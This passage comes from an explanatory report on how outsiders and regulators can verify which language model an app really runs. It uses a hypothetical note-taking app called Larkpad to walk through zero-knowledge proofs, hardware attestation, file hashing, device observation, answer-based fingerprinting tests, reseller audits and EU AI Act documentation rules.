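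A commitment identifies a model only once someone has connected it to that model's name. In *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, the verifier has to check the commitment against the model's announced identity before accepting anything. Solberg assumes a registry that publishes the commitment when the model is released, and warns that the verifier must never get the commitment from the company running the model. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment.

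Larkpad's fine-tune isn't public, so outsiders couldn't do this. As with a signature, the developer could commit to a smaller model than the one advertised, and every proof would still be valid, but for the wrong model. Signed evidence of the fine-tuning, such as the kind PAL\*M produces, could link the commitment to the named base model.

A proof can correctly show that an answer came from the committed weights even if many of them do nothing useful, which is a problem when the weights are secret. Song cites research on "hollow" models, which have the advertised number of parameters but contain zeros or simple patterns that make most of the computation trivial.

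With Sable, the verifier needs the full text that the model received, including any system prompt (the instructions that the developer placed before the note). FlashProve-Next instead commits to a hidden system prompt, so a verifier can confirm without reading it that it hasn't changed.

A proof also doesn't identify the machine that did the work. Song describes a proof as evidence that the provider has a valid record of the computation, whichever GPU performed it. Larkpad could send a note to a server, generate the summary and the proof there, and return both to the phone. The proof would be valid even though the store page falsely claimed that the computing happens on the phone.

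The app could also generate a proof for one summary and display a different one. To catch this, the user would have to give the displayed text to a checking program that Larkpad's developer didn't control.

### Is a proof easier to trust than a chip?

With attestation, the verifier trusts the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks. A proof depends instead on mathematical assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, so the owner of a server can't forge a proof by tampering with the processor.

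People still have to trust some software. A bug in the checking program could make it accept a false proof, and a mistake in the equations could leave part of the model unchecked. Anthropic's group used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but according to Solberg, they only tested the programs that carry it out. Outsiders can inspect or rewrite a checking program, which is much harder to do with a processor.

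Trusted hardware still adds far less overhead than a mathematical proof. Song cites measurements in which running a model inside an H100's trusted execution environment (TEE) reduced tokens per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Generating one of Song's own proofs takes about 103 times as long as generating the original response. To keep total proving time close to serving time, Song suggests that a provider commit to every response but prove only a random 1% of them.

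Attestation can also help protect the user's data. The Larkpad app could refuse to send a note until the server shows that it is running approved software designed to keep notes private. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the verifier, but whoever produces the proof has to read the note first.

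## What can an outsider learn by watching the device?

The owner of a device can inspect it without the vendor's help, whereas a proof or a hardware attestation exists only if somebody builds it into the product. The owner of an ordinary computer can often find the model file and hash it, but the owner of a locked phone mostly has to rely on clues, such as how much storage an app uses and whether it works without a connection.

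### Model files on a computer

A file of several gigabytes is easy to find on a desktop. In *Checking storage use*, Camden (2025) asked how to see how much space Chrome's built-in models use. Google's Thomas Steiner replied that Gemini Nano's weights were in a file named weights.bin inside a folder named after the version. He usually finds it by searching for files larger than 1 GB.

Chrome also has an internal page with a "Model Status" tab. In *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* (Leung, 2025), a user answered Leung's question about the model's version by copying "v3Nano", version 2025.06.30.1229, from that tab. The device's owner has to trust Google's software for this label, but can independently compute a hash of the base weights file. Google doesn't appear to publish hashes for Gemini Nano, so owners can only compare hashes with each other to check whether they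 have the same file. The file also excludes the adapters that, according to Google, Chrome downloads with the base model for functions that need them, such as proofreading.

Comparing copies of a model file can still show whether different devices or system versions have the same one. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues collected 1,137 files of the small models that Apple uses for jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting when to finish charging. All 22 iPadOS models in one file format had the same SHA-256 hashes as their iPhone counterparts. Of 100 compiled models for Apple TV, 51 were identical to copies from Apple's other systems, and another 33 had matching metadata. Four message-filter files from an iPhone X running iOS 16 matched files in iOS 26.1.

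### When is a hash enough for Larkpad?

Suppose Larkpad also has a laptop version that stores its 2 GB model as an ordinary file. If the owner has a trustworthy hash for that exact 4-bit file, hashing the file shows whether the model is the published one, which is the first of the four checks. The trustworthy hash should come from outside the app, for example from a signed release page.

If the hash comes from Larkpad's developer, the owner still has to trust the developer about the base model. The owner could check the base model independently only if Larkpad shipped the base model publisher's file unmodified, with the fine-tune as a separate adapter.

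If nobody has published a hash, the owner can compare the file only with other people's copies or with a hash saved earlier from the same device. Comparing it with the saved hash would at least reveal a silent update.

### Clues on a locked phone

Most phone owners can't open the folders where apps and the operating system keep their models. Agyemang and colleagues got their files mainly from system images that Apple distributes publicly and from a virtual test iPhone with some of Apple's restrictions removed. A system image doesn't include every model that may be on a phone, because Apple delivers some models as later downloads and distributes variants of others separately from the operating system for comparison tests.

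An owner can sometimes work out the model from the hardware. An Apple employee wrote on the Apple Developer Forums that Core Advanced runs on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, and on iPads (M4 chip or later) and Macs (M3 or later) with at least 12 GB of memory. Other supported devices get the smaller Core model. However, the owner can't check that the device follows Apple's rule.

Storage is a better clue for an app that comes with its own model. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile game that offers two models. Devices with at least 8 GB of memory can use Gemma 4 E2B, a 2,583 MB file. The other option is Qwen3 0.6B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. The device's owner could probably tell which model was installed by checking how much storage the app used. But the same Gemma model comes in packages of different sizes, so file size can rule out some models without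 identifying one. If Larkpad's download were only 300 MB, it almost certainly wouldn't contain a model with 4 billion parameters.

Network traffic gives some evidence of where the computing happens. If Larkpad can summarize a new note in airplane mode, it must have a working model on the phone, though it might still use a server when there is a connection. The phone's owner can record the app's traffic while it is online, but encryption usually hides the content, and a few kilobytes sent to an unfamiliar server could be a note or an ordinary usage report.

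Researchers can also look for signs of AI in the app's package. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, used a language model to interpret the names of an app's components, including the web addresses of AI services. Precision and recall both exceeded 90%, so few of the components it flagged were wrong and it missed few. A scan like this could reveal that Larkpad contains the address of a cloud model, but not which notes the app sends there. Names in code can also mislead. Seven models appeared at some point in the code of the game in *Less Is More*, but its developers only ever ran three.

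### Simon's study of Apple's language model

Simon shows how much a careful owner can learn about a model whose maker discloses little. In October 2026 he studied Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Apple's licence forbids decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering its software, so he did not open model files, take programs apart, copy anything out of memory or attach a debugger, and he left the Mac's system protection on.

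He used tools that come with macOS and Apple's public commands for using the model. The main tool was a trace of file reads, which recorded each file's name and the position and size of each read, but not the contents. He also used the system log, the lists of names that Apple's software makes public, and counters for memory and power. He ran open models on the same Mac for comparison and published his scripts and data so that others could repeat the tests.

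Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced, so Simon compiled one. He marked each line as Apple's statement, his own measurement, his inference or a third party's claim. He labelled his guesses about Apple's reasons "Assumption". The table applies the same distinction to some of his findings.

| Part | What Simon observed | What he inferred or took from Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | A 4.95 GB file, which the Mac reads in small blocks as it needs them | It holds 20 billion parameters, a figure that comes from Apple |
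| Adapter | The Mac loads the base model together with an adapter named for the public programming interface | Apple tunes each of its own features with a small adapter and retrains it for each system release |
| Safety models | Two models run in a separate process, which held 0.7 GiB of memory | They screen requests, judging by their names |
| Draft model | A component of about 9 MiB | It guesses a few tokens ahead for the main model to check, judging by its name |

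Some of these measurements support Apple's June announcement. The company wrote that the full model stays in flash storage and that a small block selects "experts", the groups of weights needed for a prompt, and periodically updates the selection. Simon's diagram shows a new selection about every 32 tokens. The main process used only 1.3 GiB of memory, so most of the 4.95 GB file must have stayed in storage. Estimating the model's size from memory use alone would therefore give a figure that is far too low. With the safety models included, Apple's system used 2.0 GiB, while an open model of the same class used about 15 GiB.

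Power readings gave further evidence that the model was running on the Mac. The Neural Engine, Apple's processor for AI, drew 4.2 watts while the model processed a prompt and 3.8 watts while it generated a response, and the graphics processor stayed idle. If an app claimed to summarize a long note locally but the device's power and memory use hardly changed, the user would have reason to suspect that a server was producing the summary.

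Simon's method identifies the design of the model but not its weights. A different set of weights with the same layout would produce the same pattern of reads and use about the same memory. His rule also excluded hashing, because computing a hash means reading the whole file. Apple also doesn't appear to publish a hash he could have compared it with. The study covers one Mac, and an iPhone gives its owner few of these tools.

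### Does a shared tokenizer reveal a model's origin?

Simon found that Core Advanced uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. A vocabulary is the list of all the pieces of text a tokenizer can produce. He calls the tokenizer the only part of Google's contribution that an outsider can measure.

Two companies are very unlikely to produce the same list of that length independently, so the match is strong evidence that Apple's model uses a Google tokenizer. The match also fits Apple's announced collaboration with Google, which used the technologies behind Gemini (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*).

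The match doesn't show that Apple started from Gemma's weights, because developers often reuse a tokenizer for a new model. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters that were trained on different amounts of text but use the same tokenizer as the first Gemma models and Gemini. For the first Gemma models, Google took a subset of Gemini's tokenizer "for compatibility", according to *Gemma* (2024). Apple could have had a similar reason. Sharing a tokenizer also makes distillation easier, because both models split text into the same tokens and the smaller one can learn from the larger one's probabilities for each token.

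A mismatch can be more useful to a sceptic than a match. If Larkpad's file had a vocabulary half the size of the named base model's, the developer would need to explain the difference. Developers can replace a tokenizer and retrain the model to suit it, but this would be an unusual amount of work for a note-taking app.

### How many apps protect their models?

How often an outsider can read an app's model depends on how many developers encrypt theirs. The best-known figures predate language models on phones. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2019 survey of 16,500 Google Play apps, which found 211 models. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of the models and obfuscated 39.2%, for example by disguising the names inside the file.

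*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese stores. The researchers found models in 1,468 apps, about 3%, mostly for tasks such as recognizing faces and reading bank cards. They counted a model as protected only if it was encrypted, which they judged by how random the file's contents looked. By that measure, 602 of the apps with models (41%) had no protection. On Google Play, only 26% of the 178 apps with models protected them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

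Another 109 apps contained software for running models but no model, so Sun and colleagues concluded that the apps downloaded one later, as Larkpad does. A survey of app packages can't show whether those downloads are encrypted. This limitation probably matters more now, because language models are often too large to include in an app.

More recent studies count different things. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier search that found 56,682 AI apps among about 7.26 million Android apps, but it didn't count how many of them protected their models. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examines 149 Android apps with language-model components, but all of them have public source code, so they aren't typical of commercial apps. Some language-model apps also use a company's servers instead of a local model. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many apps encrypt their language models.

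In a recent survey of Apple's own small models, Agyemang and colleagues could read learned weights in 368 of 1,137 files (32%). Apple hadn't necessarily encrypted the others, because the test recognized only some ways of storing weights. The test could also mistake other data for weights, since it counted some samples in which every number was the same. The survey did not cover Apple's language model.

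### Secrecy and outside checking

Developers have good reasons to hide a model. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which describes a way to keep language models secret on phones, notes that a model may cost millions of dollars to develop and that a leak could destroy its maker's lead over competitors. Secrecy can also protect users. Sun and colleagues warn that someone with a copy of a face-recognition model could more easily find images that fool it.

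Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, point out that a model on a phone is outside its developer's control, so it needs protection from tampering as well as copying. Only the protection from copying conflicts with outside checking, because a signature lets an app detect a changed model without hiding anything from the phone's owner.

Encryption interferes with checking because an encrypted file won't match the published hash of the original. A developer could encrypt the file to hide which open model an app used, perhaps to avoid the model's licence conditions. Licence terms can also hinder checking even when a file is readable. Simon, for example, chose not to open Apple's model files because of them.

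Hashes can still identify copies of the same model when the files are encrypted, if every copy uses the same key. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model in 81 apps this way. Outside inspection can also help model owners detect unpaid use. The same study found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, which suggests that some had not paid.

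Larkpad's developer could satisfy both sides fairly well by encrypting only the adapter, which contains the developer's own work, and leaving the open base file readable so that outsiders can check the base model. For a fully private model, the developer could publish a hash of the encrypted file and let an auditor confirm what it contains. Researchers can also limit what they release. Agyemang and colleagues published descriptions of Apple's models but not the weights, which they regard as Apple's intellectual property.

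The European Union's 2009 Software Directive lets people with a lawful copy of a program observe, study and test it as it runs to work out the ideas behind it, and a licence can't remove that right. It permits decompiling much more narrowly, mainly to make other software work with the program. These rules would probably help someone using Simon's methods in Europe, but it is unsettled whether a file of weights counts as a program.

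American copyright law generally prohibits bypassing technical locks such as encryption. A temporary exemption, which the Librarian of Congress renewed in 2024, covers good-faith research into security flaws. Checking whether an app uses the model it names may not qualify, because a false name isn't necessarily a security flaw. In the same review, the Librarian declined to add an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. A researcher who qualifies for the security exemption could still face a claim for breaking the licence.

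## Can a model be identified from its answers?

Even if an app hides its model file, anyone can test its answers. Tests on text alone can tell most models apart, at least when the models run on servers. But nearly all of these tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and they can flag a legitimately quantized version as a different model.

### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but models often get this wrong. *STEMMA* (2026) tested whether models identified themselves consistently across a range of prompts. When a model claimed another company's identity, it usually named a famous one, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes related mistakes, such as naming the wrong creator or claiming another model's abilities. These mistakes probably occur because models learn from text that is full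 of references to popular chatbots.

The right name isn't good evidence either, because a developer can put it in the system prompt. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, left questions about a model's identity out of their audit for this reason. Larkpad's model may give the name on the store page because the developer told it to, and it may still be the right model if it gives another name.

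### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A better test compares the app's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many answers. The tester therefore has to check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this.

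1. They choose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article.
2. They collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the model under test, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. They calculate a distance: the average count for two reference answers, plus the average for two answers from the tested model, minus twice the average for one of each.
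5. They repeat the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the reference copy, which shows how large the distance gets by luck. If the measured distance is larger than 95% of these, the tested model fails.

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two answers from the app match in 14, and a reference answer and an app answer match in 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

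With a false alarm rate of 5%, this test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarked output. These watermarks are in the text, not in the weights like AttestLLM's. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When the group compared whole models by their text, without access to the tokens, it detected every swap except some between closely related Llama models, which it caught about three times in four.

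The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. This sensitivity is a problem for Larkpad because a legitimate fine-tune would probably fail a comparison with its base model. The tester therefore needs a copy of the fine-tune itself, preferably the 4-bit version.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each an address where a company serves one model. The endpoints covered four Llama models offered by nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's model, and 11 of the 31 did. Some endpoints' answers were further from those of Meta's model than a different model's would have been. The test couldn't show why an endpoint failed. The company might have quantized the model further,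 watermarked its output or made a mistake in the settings. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

### Audits of resellers

Later audits examined companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers using LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one but less closely than the official service did. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

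The group also set up its own honest and dishonest endpoints to measure error rates. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. The corresponding rates for Model Equality Testing were 4.67% and 18.67%.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the expected quality. LLMmap matched all three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash to the advertised model, but the model scored about 37% on a medical exam through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The resellers may have been running the right model badly, or LLMmap may have been wrong.

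Lin and colleagues tested ten services that offer many companies' models through one connection. They asked 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and trained a classifier for each model on features such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was correct. The GPT-5 classifier recognized 97% of answers from the official GPT-5, and between 13% and 97% of answers from each of the nine services that offered GPT-5. If Larkpad sent long notes through a service like this, its developer could unknowingly name the wrong model.

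### Honest providers can fail too

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test called IRIS, which asks a model for random numbers or strings of digits. The answers aren't truly random, and each model is biased in a different way. In simulations where a provider secretly sent 30% of requests to a substitute model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average using 80 requests, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to test reliably.

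IRIS compared pairs of companies serving the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. It attributes this to quantization and differences in low-level software. A sensitive test can therefore detect a real difference even when no company has substituted another model.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to allow for honest differences. The test requires the claimed model's weights but needs only text from the provider.

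1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. For each answer, the claimed model calculates how surprising the text is. The score is (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation. If an answer's surprise is 130, and the model would expect 100 with a standard deviation of 8, the score is 3.75.
3. The tester adjusts the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model chooses tokens, until the scores average about zero. This cancels out changes that affect all the answers, such as a provider using a higher temperature.
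4. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute tends to leave a few of these, even if it wrote only some of the answers.
5. The provider fails if the count is above a threshold, which was between 5 and 8 in the experiments. To set it, the tester runs the claimed model locally with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, including quantized weights.

Across 26 endpoints that the group considered honest, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. But when the answers were long, it almost never detected one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B standing in for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. An app that advertised a new version while still running the previous one might be just as hard to catch.

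Allowing for more settings reduces false alarms but makes real substitutions harder to detect. With the same allowances and 200 requests, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10% substitutions. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words out of the allowed settings, the false alarm rate for Qwen's own developer rose to 27%.

The remaining false alarms are particularly relevant to phones. Nearly every app has a hidden system prompt, and one provider that openly adds its own failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Models quantized to 4 bits nearly always passed with short answers, but the five 4-bit Gemma endpoints failed between 2% and 53% of audits with long answers. Some of those endpoints' providers also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt, so quantization may not be the only cause.

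### Tracing a fine-tune to its base model

A test for an exact match can't check Larkpad's claim about its base model. Researchers have developed other tests for whether two models are related, and the most reliable ones need the weights of both models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer. Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which unit ends up with which function. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the models almost certainly share an origin. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, so the researchers can calculate exactly how likely any apparent agreement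 is.

Researchers ran a test for whether two models are related on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the fine-tuned models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated. A second version of the test works on deliberately disguised models and models of different sizes, but doesn't give exact probabilities. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

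Neither version would link a distilled model to the model it learned from if the two started from different random weights, as Apple's model and Gemini may have.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another test based on weights. It scores each block of a model separately, so it can reveal partial copying. Like the unit-matching test, it could help an auditor if Larkpad's developer let them see the 8 GB fine-tune. The owner of a laptop version might be able to use the 4-bit file instead, since rounding shouldn't change the order of the units.

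### Family resemblance in the answers

Tests that use only answers from the suspected descendant are less certain. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. The experiments covered more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so the results are unusually relevant to phones.

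*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the base model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, because a descendant often inherits the same mistakes. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5 7B gave the base model's answer to 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10. Choosing the questions requires the base model's probabilities for each option, which anyone can get if the model is open.

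Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks models for one-word answers, such as a random number, a colour or an animal, in four languages. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Collecting answers from 165 models cost about $34. Bruckner checks a claimed identity by comparing an endpoint's answers with a reference set. With the match threshold set to make false alarms and missed substitutions equally common, each rate is 7.3%, or 10.6% with only about 120 questions.

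Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. One heavily fine-tuned descendant of Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, so this test can fail to identify a model's origin after extensive fine-tuning.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result for related models |
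|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights of both models | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Found 80–90% of descendants; 90–95% of the models it flagged were descendants |
| *Stemma* | The base model's probabilities and the suspect's answers | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false alarms |
| Bruckner | One-word answers from many models | Named the right family 59.5% of the time; chance would give 18.4% |

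*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that gives exact probabilities without the suspect model's weights. The test works because models tend to remember text from late in training better than earlier text, so what a derived model remembers reflects the order of the base model's training data. The tester needs a record of that order, which developers may not want to disclose, and testing ordinary output takes a lot of text.

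### Recomputing an answer

In the third of the four checks, a tester who has the exact weights can test whether those weights produced one particular answer. For a Larkpad summary, the check would work roughly like this.

1. The app saves the note, the system prompt, the settings and the seed, a number that determines all of the software's random choices.
2. The tester gives this input to a trusted copy of the model.
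3. For each token in the summary, the copy reads the summary up to that point and works out which token it would have chosen with the same seed.
4. The tester ignores disagreements where two tokens were almost tied. If there are many larger disagreements, a different model probably wrote the summary.

Because the copy always continues from the app's own text, one harmless difference doesn't throw off every token that follows.

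*DiFR* reports that this kind of check can detect 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, about the length of one or two Larkpad summaries. Given one genuine output and one from a quantized model, it would correctly identify the quantized one more than 99.9% of the time. The reference copy for checking Larkpad would have to be the 4-bit file, because a check against the full-precision version would flag the app even if it ran the model it claimed to.

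The allowance for near-ties covers rounding differences between computers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a model can give different answers in different runs even when it always picks the most likely token. These differences can be systematic. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to identify the hardware and software running a model from its prompts and answers alone. Two makes of phone could therefore produce recognizably different text from the same model file.

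The software also has to use random numbers in the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, which doesn't use a random number when only one candidate token remains. A checking program that uses one anyway is then one random number ahead and disagrees about later tokens, even though the model is the same. An integer version of the model, like Sable's, would avoid the rounding problem but not this one.

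### Testing an app on a phone

Some parts of testing are easier when the model runs on a phone rather than a server. The tester can run the model as often as they like at no charge, and 200 summaries at 5 seconds each would take about 17 minutes. They can test in airplane mode to rule out answers coming from a server. They can also test the same copy of the app for months, as long as they turn off updates and the app doesn't fetch a new model.

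The main difficulty is that apps give testers little control. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that people outside a company usually see only a fixed interface, and can't change the prompts behind it or how the model samples its answers. A Larkpad tester can write any note, but the app will summarize it, so a note that asks for a random number or an answer to a multiple-choice question may produce only a summary of the request. A safety filter may also replace some answers, and the tester would then be testing the filter instead of the model.

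If the app always picks the most likely token, submitting the same note again will usually give the same summary, so the tester would need many different notes. Comparing summaries might still work, since *Invisible Traces* (2025) found that answers to generic prompts can be enough to identify a model's family. But Larkpad's developer trained the model to write a particular kind of summary, which may have hidden some of the patterns typical of its family.

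The lack of a reference copy is harder to solve. Larkpad's developer could give the 4-bit fine-tune and the system prompt to an auditor in confidence. For Gemini Nano or Apple's model, the maker would have to provide the copy. Without a reference copy, testers can compare two phones, or the same phone before and after an update, much as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes in a server's model over time. These comparisons could show that the models differ, but not whether either is the advertised one.

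A tester needs several reference models to tell quantization from substitution. For Larkpad, these might be the claimed 4-billion-parameter model at 8, 4 and 3 bits, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. If the app's answers were clearly closest to the smaller model's, that would suggest substitution. The result may be unclear, though, because a badly quantized model's answers can differ more from the original's than a different model's do. The faulty builds that Patodiya found on Ollama would probably fail any of these tests, although they were correctly named.

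### False alarms across many apps

Even a fairly accurate test will wrongly flag many apps if most developers are honest. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 apps, 20 of which run a different model from the one their developers claim. If the test detects 80% of substitutions and has a 5% false alarm rate, it will flag about 16 of those 20 apps and about 49 of the 980 whose developers told the truth.

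- It correctly flags 20 × 0.80 = 16 apps.
- It wrongly flags 980 × 0.05 = 49 apps.

About three quarters of the 65 flagged apps are false alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce these to about 10, but the test would probably also miss more of the 20 substitutions.

Retesting the 65 apps with new notes would clear most of those that failed by bad luck. It wouldn't clear an honest app that failed because of its system prompt or quantization, since those would affect the retest too. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the developer for the model file, but it is weak grounds for a penalty by itself.

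### Providers that recognize a test

These error rates also depend on the provider treating a test like any other request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognize test questions and answer them differently. *Stemma* explicitly assumes that this doesn't happen. *API-TAIL*'s tests are harder to recognize because they use ordinary requests. For Larkpad, testing with realistic notes would be safer than using a published list of questions.

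A server could answer tests with the advertised model and everything else with a smaller one. This is harder for an app in airplane mode, because it would need both models on the phone, and the extra storage might reveal the substitution.

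## What can regulators require and check?

If an app's answers look suspicious, a regulator may be able to order the developer to hand over the model, depending on the country. As of December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed inspection powers, China comes closest to requiring apps to name their model, and the United States mainly penalizes false claims. None of the three requires developers to publish anything that would let a user match an app's weights to a named model.

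### What EU law requires apps to tell users

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for "AI systems", the products built on them. Larkpad is an AI system, and its developer is the "provider". Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the text as the EU amended it in July.

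Providers have to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. They also have to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Products on sale before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Neither rule requires the provider to name the model. Larkpad may not need to mark its summaries, because the Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text.

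The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the lower of the two applies, so a developer with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

A false model name is more likely to break consumer law, which the AI Act leaves in place. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits false statements about a product's main characteristics if they would influence a buyer. It also lets national authorities make a trader provide evidence for a factual claim. If Larkpad's developer advertised a 4-billion-parameter model and shipped one with 3 billion, an authority could demand evidence without having to identify the model itself. The authority would still have to show that the difference mattered to buyers, which might be hard if the smaller model's summaries were about as good as the larger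 one's.

### What model makers have to document

The Act's rules on models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 4 billion parameters reaches this level after about 4.2 trillion tokens:

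6 × 4 billion × 4.2 trillion ≈ 10^23.

Some models small enough for a phone therefore count. Their makers have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and give some information to developers who build on the model. They also have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The summary describes the data, so it wouldn't help anyone recognize the weights.

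The documentation required by the Act must include the model's architecture, number of parameters and release date, but the Act doesn't list a hash. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits companies that sign it to recording evidence of each model's authenticity, where available, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed".

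The hash isn't meant for the public, or even for app developers. The table shows who can get some of the entries in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The AI Office and national authorities have to request these entries, and national authorities do so through the AI Office.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Developers who build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
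| Base model, if this is a fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash or other proof of authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Size range, such as 500 million to 5 billion | No | Yes | Yes |

Models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters fall in the same size range, so this entry wouldn't reveal a substitution like the one in the Larkpad example.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google and Microsoft as signatories, but not Apple, Meta or Samsung. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, so Apple may not have to record a hash of its on-device model. Google may have recorded hashes for Gemini Nano that the AI Office could request. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

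A more detailed technical standard could eventually specify how to identify a model. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025).

Signatories also promise to keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after a model goes on the market. If the documentation included a hash, a regulator could find out in June which file the company had recorded in March. But the company doesn't promise to keep the weights, so the regulator might not be able to get a copy of that file to test.

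### Larkpad's fine-tune is too small to count

Two exemptions leave Larkpad's model almost entirely undocumented. The Act requires documentation for an open model only if the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The publisher of Larkpad's base model therefore probably doesn't have to prepare any. But anyone can download an open model and hash it, so the missing documentation matters less than it seems.

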